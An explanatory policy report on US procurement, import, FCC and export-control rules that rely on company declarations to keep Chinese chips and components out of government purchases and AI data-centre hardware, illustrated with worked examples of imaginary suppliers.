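From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023 will bar US government agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies. They are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes chips that other companies design; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes working memory; and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash storage. The ban will apply even though routine chemical tests, which can detect lead in a solder joint, cannot identify a chip's maker.

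The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), the group of agencies that writes the government's purchasing rules, decides the details of the ban. It asked for comments in May 2024 and released a proposed rule on 17 February 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026). *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the proposal the "second and penultimate step". The comment period closed on 20 April, and no final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the council could still change the details.

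### What agencies may no longer buy

The ban covers chips that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or their subsidiaries, affiliates or successors design, produce or provide. It applies even if SMIC makes a chip that a German company sells under its own name, although a parts list that names only the seller would not show that SMIC made it. The proposed rule counts diodes as semiconductors, so the ban extends to parts that cost a few cents. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense can also add companies tied to the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern.

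The rule would apply to off-the-shelf goods and even to the smallest purchases, which are exempt from many procurement rules. It would also apply to commercial IT services, including when a cloud company rents AI servers to an agency. It would not cover most other commercial services, such as hotel rooms.

The ban has generous exceptions for old equipment. A cloud company could keep using servers it bought before the ban took effect, and agencies could still use banned chips as spare parts for equipment they already owned. In 2030, an agency could apparently put a CXMT memory module into a server from 2026, but it could not buy a new server with the same module. Commercial products with no alternative source would have until 23 December 2028 to comply.

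A wider prohibition protects critical systems, mainly those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. For these systems, an agency may not buy an electronic product that *uses* another product containing a banned chip. In one of the council's examples, an agency cannot buy a ground station that controls a drone if the drone contains a banned chip, even if the station contains none. A complete bill of materials (BOM) for the station would not reveal the chip, because the drone is not one of the station's parts.

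The proposed rule does not define "use". The software and controllers that run an AI data centre may send commands to chillers, backup power supplies and cameras from dozens of makers. If the term is read broadly, the seller of a controller for a critical system would have to find out which chips are in all of that equipment.

### From the inquiry to the contract

Before bidding, a company must make a reasonable inquiry, which the proposed rule defines as one meant to uncover any information "in the entity's possession", including what the company has learned from outside sources. The company might search its suppliers' websites or use a commercial tool for tracing supply chains. If it still doesn't know whether a product complies, it must require its direct suppliers to make their own inquiries and sign a declaration, which the rule calls a "certification". If those suppliers don't know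 either, they do the same with their own suppliers.

The inquiry does not have to include an independent audit or any other formal review. A company acting in good faith may rely on its supplier's declaration unless it finds a discrepancy or has reason to doubt it. The company also does not have to submit a bill of materials.

By submitting an offer, a bidder declares that it has made a reasonable inquiry and will not supply banned chips, apart from any it discloses. For each disclosed chip, it must provide, as far as it knows, the product's brand and model, the chip's maker, and where the chip was designed, fabricated, packaged and tested. It must also explain what the chip does, how that affects the risk, and whether a compliant alternative exists. The bidder therefore provides component data only if it finds a banned chip, and that data includes much of what a good hardware bill of materials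 (HBOM) would contain.

The agency then decides whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver, or whether to buy from another bidder. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to two years at a time, but must consult the Secretary of Commerce on whether a compliant product is available at a reasonable price, and the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence on whether the waiver would endanger critical security interests. Several senior officials can also grant waivers for any agency on national security grounds.

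The winning bidder must extend the ban to its electronics suppliers through a flow-down clause in their contracts. If it later learns or has reason to suspect that it has supplied a banned chip it did not disclose, it must report this in writing within 72 hours, even if an exception might apply. Section 5949 allows up to 60 days for reports about critical systems. The council chose the shorter deadline for all reports because agencies have a better chance of limiting the harm if they hear quickly.

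The ban would also help some private buyers. A chip designer that uses US technology and buys from SMIC would have to tell its non-government customers which of its products contain banned chips. If it didn't, it would have to pay for any corrective work. But this duty applies only to purchases from SMIC or from companies that officials add later. A designer whose only banned purchases came from CXMT or YMTC would not have to tell private customers, so an AI company could buy its products without learning that they contain memory from either company.

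### One memory chip on its way to an agency

Suppose CXMT makes a memory chip in China and sells it to Larch, an imaginary company in Malaysia. Larch solders the chip onto a memory module, adds its own label and sells the module to Maple, an imaginary US server maker. Maple installs the module in an AI server and sells the server to a federal agency in January 2028.

| Company | What it signs | What it can know about the chip |
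|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Nothing under the rule | It made the chip. |
| Larch | A declaration to Maple | Its purchasing records and the markings on the chip name CXMT. |
| Maple | A declaration to the agency, made by submitting the offer | It has Larch's declaration, and could inspect the module. |
| The agency | The contract | It has Maple's declaration, and could inspect the server. |

Larch could make a false declaration without meaning to. It might use CXMT chips in modules for Chinese customers and other chips in modules for the United States, then mix up the chips during a shortage. Or it might buy CXMT chips from a broker who had printed another maker's name on them. Its purchasing records would then support the false declaration, and perhaps only the broker and CXMT would know the truth.

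Maple could catch the simpler mistakes with little effort. Its staff could read the markings on the chips, after removing the module's metal cover if it had one. Memory modules usually also store a code identifying the maker of their chips, which software can read without anyone opening the server. Because Larch writes that code, checking it could reveal a mix-up but would not reveal a determined fraud. The proposed rule does not require Maple to make either check.

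Suppose that in March 2028 a Maple technician replaces a faulty module and sees CXMT's name on a chip. Maple has 72 hours to report what it knows to the agency's contracting officer. If its paperwork doesn't show which other servers have modules from the same batch, Maple will have to inspect the servers to find out.

### How the safe harbours affect the incentive to look

Section 5949 includes safe harbours that shield companies from civil liability when they report banned chips, since their reports would otherwise be evidence against them. Agencies also may not use such a report to declare a company "not presently responsible", a finding that would keep it from winning contracts.

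The conditions depend on who made the product. If another company manufactured or assembled it, a timely report is enough. A contractor reporting its own product must also have made a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to identify and remove the banned chips. Maple's case is unclear because Larch made the module but Maple assembled the server. Its lawyers would probably advise it to prepare for the stricter condition.

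The safe harbours give Maple a good reason to report the chip once the technician has seen it, but much less reason to look for such chips in the first place. Maple already meets the rule's standard as long as it has Larch's declaration and no reason to doubt it. If it opens a sample of modules and finds something suspicious, the 72-hour deadline begins, and Maple may have to stop deliveries and replace modules in servers it has already sold. The stricter condition gives Maple some reason to inspect, because inspection records would help it show that it had made a comprehensive effort.

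The wording also leaves some doubt about how much protection a company gets. It rules out liability "on the basis of such notification". A court might read this as protecting Maple from any civil case about the reported chip, or only as preventing the report from being held against Maple, which would still be liable if its original declaration had been reckless. A company that feared the second reading would be more reluctant to look for banned chips in its products.

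### Why the government settled for declarations

The FAR Council considered asking contractors for evidence such as an HBOM. It decided against this "at this time", citing the electronics industry's current use of HBOMs and the likely cost, and said a later rule could add the requirement. The council believes the inquiry and the declaration reduce the risk enough, because the consequences of breaking the rule will deter contractors.

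The council expects the rule to cost $530 million in the first year and about $1.86 billion over ten years, before discounting. Companies would bear about 97% of this. The council expects 45,900 prime contractors, which sell directly to the government, and 229,500 of their suppliers to make inquiries. It estimates that a prime contractor would take an average of 12 hours to review all its electronic products, at a first-year cost of about $1,118, and that a supplier would take four hours to check one product, at a cost of $380.

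These averages include many small firms with simple products, so they are a poor guide to AI servers. The council had no data on how many suppliers each prime contractor would need to ask, so it assumed five, but a server maker may have hundreds. One of the larger figures, the $152 million first-year cost of redesigning products, also looks wrong. The council assumes that 115 manufacturers will spend an average of $325,000 each, which comes to about $37 million. The smaller figure fits the published total much better.

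The Federal Register notice gives no estimate for the cost of requiring HBOMs. If preparing them cost each prime contractor $10,000, the total would be $459 million, nearly doubling companies' expected first-year spending. The cost might be far higher for a server maker than for a firm selling a few simple devices. The council could have limited the requirement to critical systems, where an undetected chip could do the most harm, but the notice does not discuss this option.

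Eighteen respondents commented in 2024. Some warned the council not to go beyond what Congress required. Others pointed out that banned parts can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacturing, and they urged the council to limit costs and protect confidential information. In response to the last concern, the government gave companies a way to submit business secrets with their comments, as a second notice in the Federal Register (2024) explained. Declarations protect such secrets better than hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) do.

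The complexity of the supply chain is a weaker argument for relying on declarations, because if a banned chip can enter at almost any stage, a single mistaken declaration near the bottom can make every declaration above it false. The council also justifies the ban by saying that someone could insert a backdoor or malicious firmware during production, and that this is much harder to find once the chip is inside a product. That would favour checking modules before Maple installs them.

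The council's reliance on deterrence depends largely on the False Claims Act, with its triple damages and an extra penalty for each false claim. Suppose Maple saves $200,000 by using CXMT memory in a $10 million order, and a court treats the full price as the government's loss. Maple would owe $30 million. Ignoring the extra penalties, deliberate cheating would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught were above

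200,000 / 30,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Employees make detection more likely. The act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and usually gives them 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A purchasing clerk who knows the company is buying CXMT chips therefore has a strong financial reason to come forward.

The threat is strongest against Maple, which has US assets and a government contract but may know nothing about the chip. Larch could also be liable if it knowingly caused Maple to submit a false claim, but the US government may struggle to collect money from a small company in Malaysia. The act also does little about honest mistakes.

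The government could get stronger proof without auditing every supplier. It could buy a few servers each year, open them and read the markings on the memory, much as European inspectors buy electronics and test them for lead. This would catch mix-ups and careless suppliers, though it would miss chips with false markings. The proposed rule includes no such programme. Without one, the government would learn about most violations only when a contractor or whistleblower reported them.

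### A public list of companies that vouch for themselves

The Department of Commerce is considering a website listing companies that have declared their products free of banned chips. A contractor could rely on the list without asking further questions, unless it found a discrepancy or had reason to doubt an entry.

Larch could publish one declaration instead of answering hundreds of server makers separately. Maple could check the list in a minute. Competitors and former employees could also see the declaration, and might know if it was false.

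The council does not describe any check on companies before they join the list. If Larch was listed by mistake, every server maker that trusted the entry could repeat the error to the government in good faith. The entries also seem to cover a company's products as a whole. If so, Larch could not join while it sold even one module with CXMT chips, even if all its modules for US customers complied. A list of individual products with revision numbers would be more useful to both companies, but Larch would have to keep it up to date.

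### What happened under the telecom ban

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act took a similar approach to telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. Part A has barred agencies from buying the equipment since August 2019. Part B has barred them since August 2020 from contracting with companies that use it, even in work unrelated to the government. Contractors attest to their own compliance after a reasonable inquiry, which need not include an audit, and must report violations within one business day.

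Lawyers had wondered whether Section 5949 would also cover what contractors use themselves, according to *Decoupling Chinese Chips* in the National Law Review. The proposed rule is narrower than Part B, so Maple could keep YMTC drives in its payroll computers and still sell compliant servers to an agency.

Enforcement of Section 889 gives some reason to doubt that declarations are enough. In July 2023, the inspector general of the General Services Administration reported that contractors were offering banned telecom equipment through the main purchasing programme the agency runs for other agencies. The inspector general concluded that relying on contractors' own declarations had not kept the equipment out, and that the General Services Administration had done too little about repeat offenders. Court cases over false Section 889 declarations seem to be rare, which could mean that most contractors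 comply or that few violations come to light.

The inspectors could find banned equipment in contractors' price lists because a camera usually has a recognisable brand and model number. A CXMT chip in a Larch module would not appear on a price list, so if declarations failed to keep out branded cameras, they will probably be less effective at keeping out chips.

### Stricter evidence for defence circuit boards

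In July 2026, the Defense Department suggested a more demanding system for printed circuit boards, on which chips are mounted. Its notice, DFARS Case 2022-D011, concerns a separate law that, from 1 January 2027, bars the department from buying certain boards from companies located in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It was an advance notice, in which the department asks for comments on its ideas before proposing a rule, though some in the industry have called it a proposed rule. The comment period ran until 31 August.

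Most commercial products would probably be exempt. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026), the ban would cover boards in commercial products only if they went into military command systems, weapons or other systems the Department of War considers sensitive. The rule would cover an AI server used in a targeting system but might exempt the same model used for office work.

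Where the ban applied, a contractor would need more than a supplier's declaration. Before using a covered board, it would have to collect and check certificates and manufacturing records from every supplier and facility involved. To get a waiver for a board from a barred country, it would need certificates from independent assessors, full traceability data and a verification report from an approved assembler. It would also have to explain why it couldn't buy the board elsewhere and how it planned to switch to another source.

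The department also wants contractors and testing facilities to keep board inspection images for ten years after the last delivery or for the life of the defence system, whichever is longer. Contractors could not cite trade secrets to refuse the government access to their records, although the department would promise to treat the data as confidential. Crowell & Moring note that the department asked companies whether these protections go far enough and how much time and work the certificates would take.

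This is much closer to what critics of paper assurance want. In *The Tectonic Shift in Electronic Supply Chain Assurance*, Cohen (2026) argues that contractors should verify hardware's origin with independent evidence instead of declarations. Cohen runs Cybord, which sells component inspection, so he stands to gain from stricter rules. But he fairly points out that the notice calls for strong evidence about the board and far less about the parts soldered to it. If Larch mounted a CXMT chip on a board with perfect records, the chip could still reach the Defense Department based on Larch's declaration.

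The White House order of July 2026, which calls for complete nested BOMs in important defence purchases, could close part of that gap. A BOM that named the maker of every chip would let the department search for CXMT directly. Larch would still supply those names, so the department would need to open some modules to check the entries.

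## Import rules that rest on importers' declarations

The Section 5949 ban binds companies that sell to the US government. An import rule reaches further, because it also covers a cloud company that buys equipment only for itself. The fullest American example so far is a rule on cars from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also administers US export controls. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bans Chinese and Russian connectivity technology from passenger vehicles and relies mainly on a signed declaration for enforcement.

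Some members of Congress want similar rules for AI. In October 2025, five Republicans who chair House committees and subcommittees asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting Chinese equipment in AI data centres, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### What a car importer declares

The hardware ban covers the parts that let a car communicate with the outside world, such as mobile network modems, Wi-Fi chips and the microcontrollers that run them. Unlike Section 5949, it leaves out diodes.

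The bureau defines a Chinese supplier by control as well as location. A factory in Malaysia counts if a Chinese company owns it. A US company's subsidiary in Shanghai counts too, because Chinese law applies there. Ordinary customs paperwork records a product's country of origin, so it would not identify the Malaysian factory as a Chinese supplier. The bureau gives this as a reason for requiring a separate declaration.

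The process works as follows:

1. The importer investigates its supply chain. It may rely on its suppliers' assessments or hire outside researchers, but it doesn't have to use a third party.
2. The chief executive, another officer who can bind the company, or an employee whom they designate signs a declaration. It states that no company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied the hardware, and that the importer carried out due diligence.
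3. The importer files the declaration at least 60 days before the first import of each model year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, carmakers must also file before importing or selling cars with covered software, if the transaction involves a foreign interest.
4. The importer keeps its supporting business records for ten years.
5. If it discovers an error that could mislead the bureau about the hardware's true source, it files a correction within 60 days.

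The signer declares that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, subject to the criminal law on false statements to the government. An importer that relies on suppliers' assessments must also certify that it has taken "all possible measures" to ensure the bureau can get the supporting documents. A supplier can send confidential documents directly to the bureau, without revealing trade secrets to the importer.

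The bureau can demand the records to verify a declaration, including documents on lower-tier suppliers. If it finds that a supplier has Chinese ties, it can notify other importers that they may not use that supplier, so one investigation could correct many declarations.

### Why the bureau dropped the bill of materials

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), the proposed version of the rule, would also have required importers and carmakers to submit a hardware or software bill of materials with each declaration, along with a list of the outside computers the hardware connects to.

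The final rule requires neither a bill of materials nor a list of outside computers. Companies had complained that the proposal did not explain what a bill of materials should contain or whether they would have to send a new one after every change. They also feared that hackers could steal the lists from the government. Suppliers in tiers one and two objected that giving a carmaker a bill of materials would disclose proprietary information. App providers choose many of the outside computers, so a hardware maker could not produce a complete list of them.

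In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the bill of materials one acceptable form of record, which an importer keeps and submits only if the bureau asks for it. But the bureau refused to drop the declaration. Without it, the bureau would see the records only after the parts were in cars, and carmakers rarely manage to recall every affected vehicle. The bureau also expects companies to check their suppliers more carefully if someone has to sign a declaration beforehand.

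This is a reasonable argument for a declaration, but by not keeping bills of materials on file, the bureau gave up the ability to search them all for a newly discovered Chinese subsidiary. Under the final rule, officials have to work out which importers to ask. The bureau warns that public information often doesn't reveal a supplier's ties to China, and it acknowledges that the final approach requires more trust in companies' statements.

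Nobody yet knows how accurate the hardware declarations will be. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and the hardware ban with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. Until then, eCFR's *§ 791.308 Exemptions* exempts hardware importers from filing declarations.

### What an applicant for FCC approval declares

A different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), regulates data centre equipment. Most electronic devices can interfere with radio signals, so they need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment that Congress or a security agency has found to be an unacceptable risk. It cannot authorise new models of listed equipment, which in effect bans their import.

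The FCC's Covered List began with named companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. It now also restricts whole categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*).

Until recently, another manufacturer could put a Huawei chip in its own product and still get FCC authorisation. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) closed this gap in July. The rule bars a device that contains a listed company's digital component if the FCC would have refused the device had that company made it. It took effect on 8 September, according to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter.

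The FCC calls these parts "logic-bearing hardware components". The definition covers any part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, which would include nearly every processor, memory chip and microcontroller in an AI server. It excludes simple capacitors, resistors and cables, as well as software and firmware.

The rule doesn't restrict a server maker's use of chips from CXMT, SMIC or YMTC, the companies named in Section 5949, because they are not on the Covered List. One commenter asked the FCC to add them, but the FCC cannot do so on its own initiative. Huawei's entry covers its telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. A network switch containing a Huawei chip would therefore be barred from authorisation, but it is less clear whether an ordinary server containing one would be.

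In its declaration about components, an applicant must state that the equipment is not covered equipment and whether the applicant itself is on the Covered List. The declaration does not name any chips or chip makers. To sign it honestly, the applicant now has to know who made the digital parts, but the FCC does not see how the applicant found out.

Many servers require even less contact with the FCC. A device that deliberately transmits radio signals, such as a Wi-Fi router, needs approval from a certification body and receives an FCC ID. For a device that does not, such as a server without a radio, the supplier can usually make a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity instead. The component ban also covers these devices, but Lerman Senter notes that the FCC keeps no database of them.

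### The FCC's proposal for signed parts lists

The FCC has proposed a bill-of-materials requirement similar to one the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped. Applicants for certification would submit a signed hardware bill of materials and a software equivalent. They would name the producer and place of production of the device and of every component, and give each location's percentage of the total component value. They would have to report changes within 30 days.

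An alleged fraud shows why this would help. In July 2026, the FCC began proceedings against Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming that its drones were made in the United States. Odyssey's application named an American assembler, though the rules didn't require it to, and the assembler denied having assembled the drones. The FCC says it discovered the alleged falsehood only because Odyssey had included that name.

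A false hardware bill of materials (HBOM) would give investigators names and places to check, while a bare statement that a device is "not covered" gives them much less. An importer could still submit a false list, but it would need suppliers willing to back it up, or would have to rely on nobody contacting them.

The FCC estimates that preparing an HBOM could cost up to $10,000 per product and that about half of products already meet the proposed requirements. It asked companies for evidence on both figures. It also suggested limiting the requirement to riskier products or parts, such as semiconductors and optical transceivers. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association that represents AI infrastructure companies, was among those that filed comments in September. INCOMPAS and others had previously warned that broad component bans could cover harmless parts and be impractical.

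As written, the HBOM requirement would apply to applications for certification, so it would not cover servers authorized through a supplier's declaration. A separate proposal would require companies to register those devices, but registration alone would not reveal who made their chips.

### Where the transceiver and power measures stand

*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reported in August that the FCC was working on an import ban for new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reported that the government might impose the ban by adding transceivers to its list of security risks, but that a security agency or Congress would first have to make a finding.

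Two articles in September reported that the FCC's final equipment rules did not include Chinese optical transceivers. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* ("Chinese optical transceivers left out of US rules"), cited a South China Morning Post report, and Lee and Cheng (2026) reported the same in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. Both articles apparently concerned the general equipment rules that had just taken effect. The separate import ban was still moving forward in mid-November, according to AsiaOne, and does not seem to have been published by early December.

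The general rules do apply to some transceivers. A transceiver with digital electronics is a logic-bearing component, so one made by Huawei, which is on the Covered List, could prevent a network switch from being authorised. A transceiver from a Chinese company that is not on the list would not.

If the FCC publishes a ban, importers will need to know whether "Chinese" refers to the factory's location or the maker's owner, as suppliers do with the cloud companies' requests. Components complicate the question further, because a transceiver assembled in China may contain a laser from elsewhere. Kwon notes that Chinese transceiver makers depend on foreign suppliers for some advanced optical components.

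The FCC has already added foreign-made power inverters to the Covered List. In early August, Hendel and Desrochers described the restricted equipment as a kind used in solar energy projects. In mid-September, *US FCC, White House tighten controls on power systems* (Tu, 2026) reported that new controls were creating uncertainty for Taiwanese suppliers. A ban on all foreign-made inverters affects Taiwanese companies as well as Chinese ones.

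Many backup power supplies in data centres contain an inverter, which turns direct current, such as that from a battery, into alternating current. Whether the restriction covers a particular supply depends on whether the FCC treats the whole unit as an inverter, so buyers should check with the manufacturer before ordering a new model.

### How the regional value formula works

Many AI servers for the US market come from factories in Mexico. In September 2026, the United States was pressing Mexico to tighten its rules of origin for AI hardware, which would limit parts from outside North America, particularly China. *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026) reported on 21 September that the Mexican government had begun consulting Taiwanese server manufacturers about ten days earlier.

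Rules of origin decide whether a product counts as North American and can therefore receive better tariff treatment. Some rules ask whether assembly changed the product's customs category. Others require a minimum regional value, which the current North American trade agreement, the USMCA, lets companies calculate as

regional value = (transaction value − value of non-originating materials) / transaction value.

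The transaction value is roughly the price of the finished product. Non-originating materials are parts that do not qualify as North American. They include parts of unknown origin, so a manufacturer gains nothing by not asking where its parts came from.

Suppose a Mexican factory sells a server with one AI accelerator for $50,000:

| Part or cost | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | $30,000 | Taiwan |
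| Main processor | $4,000 | United States |
| Memory | $4,000 | South Korea |
| Network card and transceivers | $2,000 | China |
| Circuit board and power supply | $2,000 | Mexico |
| Case, cables and cooling | $1,000 | Mexico |
| Assembly, testing, overheads and profit | $7,000 | Mexico |

The accelerator, memory and network parts are non-originating and cost $36,000, so the regional value is

(50,000 − 36,000) / 50,000 = 28%.

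If the rule required 60%, the server would fail. Replacing the Chinese network parts with Mexican ones at the same price would raise the result only to 32%. Replacing the Korean memory as well would bring it to 40%, and the server would still fail because of the accelerator.

If the accelerator instead qualifies as North American and everything else stays the same, the regional value rises to 88%. The factory could then buy every other part from China, for $13,000 in total, and the server would still pass with 74%. A server full of Chinese components could pass a rule meant to keep them out, even though a server without any could fail it. To prevent this, negotiators would need a separate limit on Chinese parts, or rules for particular components.

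The accelerator's own origin may be hard to determine. If a foundry makes the silicon in Arizona and another company packages it in Taiwan, the finished accelerator would normally lose its North American status under the USMCA. If the HBOM names only the Arizona foundry, the regional value would appear to be 88%, when the correct figure, given the packaging site, is 28%. A supplier can easily leave out the packaging site, as Hazel did for its controller chip.

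Declared prices matter just as much. If the factory declared the Taiwanese accelerator at $14,000 instead of $30,000, its non-originating materials would fall to $20,000 and the server would reach exactly 60%. The server would also reach 60% if the factory declared a selling price of $90,000 instead of $50,000. Companies under common ownership can do this most easily because they set the prices they charge each other. Customs officials can reject such a price only if they notice that it is wrong.

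### What an official could check at the border

The declarations differ in how much a customs official could learn from the goods themselves:

| Rule | What the company declares | What an official could check on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicles | No company with Chinese or Russian ties designed, made or supplied the hardware | Whether a declaration exists, and the makers' names on the parts |
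| FCC component ban | The device is not covered equipment | The FCC ID, if the device has one, and the chip markings if the official opens it |
| Foreign-made inverters | The model has authorisation or is exempt | The type of product and its model number |
| Regional value | The product reaches the required percentage | The accelerator's model and markings, and whether the declared price is plausible |

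The inverter restriction is the easiest to check. An inverter arriving from abroad is usually foreign-made, so the official mainly needs to find out whether that model has authorisation and doesn't have to trace who owns the manufacturer.

Ownership is the hardest to check because a part looks the same whoever owns the factory. A chip marking may name the maker, but it won't show that a Chinese investor controls the maker through a shareholders' agreement. To check ownership under the vehicle rule, an official would need company records, which could be in a country that refuses to cooperate.

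The full regional value calculation also depends on records at the Mexican factory, including purchase invoices and evidence of each part's origin. Under the USMCA, customs authorities can question the manufacturer or visit the factory, usually after the server has entered the country. But they may not need to check every part. For the server in the example to reach 60%, its non-originating materials can cost at most $20,000. An official who knows that the accelerator costs about $30,000 and finds that it came from Taiwan can reject the claim without checking anything else.

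## Declarations about transistor counts in chip manufacturing

In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. US export controls had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. The die had reached Huawei through an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

Alper, a Reuters reporter, describes a January 2025 US rule as a response to this discovery. The rule concerns foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Foundries used to rely largely on their customers' word about how powerful a chip was. The rule is instead based on how many transistors, or tiny switches, the finished chip contains and on who vouches for that number.

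### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the accelerator was an Ascend 910B. The House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies through it in 2023 and 2024. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee says only "potentially millions". Sophgo denied in 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei.

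Taking the accelerator apart could show who made the die, but only order records could link it to Sophgo. Sophgo's statements to TSMC about the chip do not seem to be public, nor does the design file it supplied.

A foundry in TSMC's position had little to check a customer's statement against. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives two reasons in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A contract could forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even a foundry with permission could find it hard to judge the chip's performance from the file. The file describes the shapes to print in each layer of the chip, and a foundry can print them without knowing what the circuits will compute.

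From October 2023, BIS told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory in most AI accelerators) was a warning sign, whatever the customer said about the chip's performance. A foundry that saw such a product had to investigate and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A foundry with an order for a 49-billion-transistor chip therefore had no guidance on how to verify the customer's description. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold, then pay another company to package it into a more powerful product.

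When BIS issued the foundry rule, it also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive US technology. Mondaq quotes BIS as giving a risk of diversion to Huawei among its reasons. The listing stopped Sophgo from ordering more dies, but Huawei could look for another intermediary that was not on the list.

### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

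Under the rule, BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry or packaging company exports is a restricted AI chip for data centres. A chip is "advanced" if the foundry used a manufacturing generation of 16/14 nanometres or below, or a transistor design that is not flat. This definition covers the main processor in nearly every recent phone and laptop, so most of the chips that meet it are harmless.

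The exporter has to follow the licensing rules for AI chips unless it can overcome the presumption. As BIS first wrote the rule, there were three ways to do so:

1. An approved or authorised designer designed the chip.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It then attests that the transistor count of the finished package is below the limit.
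3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit for the second and third routes depends on whether the package contains HBM and when the export takes place:

| Finished package | Date of export | Transistor count must be below |
|---|---|---|
| With HBM | Any | 30 billion |
| Without HBM | 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion |
| Without HBM | 2027 | 35 billion |
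| Without HBM | 2029 or later | 40 billion |

BIS gives no separate figure for 2028 in its explanation. The limits probably rise because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation, while a chip without HBM is less likely to be a leading AI accelerator.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Boeing. US officials had reviewed each company's ownership and its record on export controls. BIS accepts an approved designer's own statement of a chip's performance, so this route still relies on a declaration about function, but the declaration comes from a company the government has vetted.

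An authorised designer has had less scrutiny. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers lower risk, and it must not have a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also give information to the foundry, which reports quarterly to BIS on the designer, its restricted or presumed-restricted chips and the quantities sold. The foundry completes a questionnaire on warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much.

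BIS meant this status to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have to apply for approval to count as authorised. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that the designer would lose the status 180 days after applying. In April, BIS (2026) moved the 13 April date to 31 December.

### Counting the transistors in one die

BIS does not ask anyone to count individual transistors. It defines an approximate count for each die:

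approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area.

The density is the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose a die measures 600 square millimetres and the process can fit 90 million transistors into each one. The count is

600 × 90 million = 54 billion.

This die is over every limit in the table. If it had HBM, it would also have triggered the earlier warning at 50 billion.

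A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the maximum transistor density of the process. It knows both numbers without asking the customer, because it runs the process and printed the die. The real count will usually be lower, because no designer fills a whole die at the maximum density. The estimate is therefore crude, but a customer can't reduce it by misdescribing the circuits.

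At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30 billion limit corresponds to a die of about 333 square millimetres. Close to the limit, a small difference in the density figure decides whether a die passes. A 330-square-millimetre die passes at 90 million per square millimetre, with 29.7 billion transistors, but fails at 92 million, with about 30.4 billion. Foundries often offer several layout styles with different densities for the same process, so an auditor should ask which figure the foundry used and whether it uses the same one for every customer.

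A chip's transistor count also doesn't reliably indicate its purpose. A large processor for network equipment could exceed 30 billion transistors and still be of little use for training AI models. BIS chose the count because companies in the supply chain can verify it, while performance depends on details that the designer may hide or misstate.

### Why packaging settles the count

The limit applies to the finished package, which may contain several dies. Suppose Willow, an imaginary chip designer that is neither approved nor authorised, splits its 600-square-millimetre design into two 300-square-millimetre dies with 27 billion transistors each. It orders them from Birch, the foundry in the network card example. Willow tells Birch that each die will go into its own package, for use in network equipment.

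If this is true, each package is below the limit. If Willow puts two dies side by side in one package, the total is 54 billion. Birch would make the same dies in both cases, so even a perfect inspection of them could not reveal Willow's plan.

The companies in the chain know different things about the final count:

| Company | What it can establish itself | What it must learn from others |
|---|---|---|
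| Willow, the designer | The planned contents of the package | The process density, from Birch |
| Birch, if it only makes the dies | The count for each die | How many dies go into a package, and whether it contains HBM |
| Birch, if it also packages them | The count for the whole package | Nothing, if it made all the dies |
| Cedar, a separate packaging company | The number and size of the dies, and whether there is HBM | The process density, from Birch |
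| A server maker | The model number | The count |

Willow knows its own plan from the start, but it also has the strongest reason to lie. In the second and third routes, Birch or Cedar therefore signs the declaration instead, and it covers something the signer's own staff have assembled.

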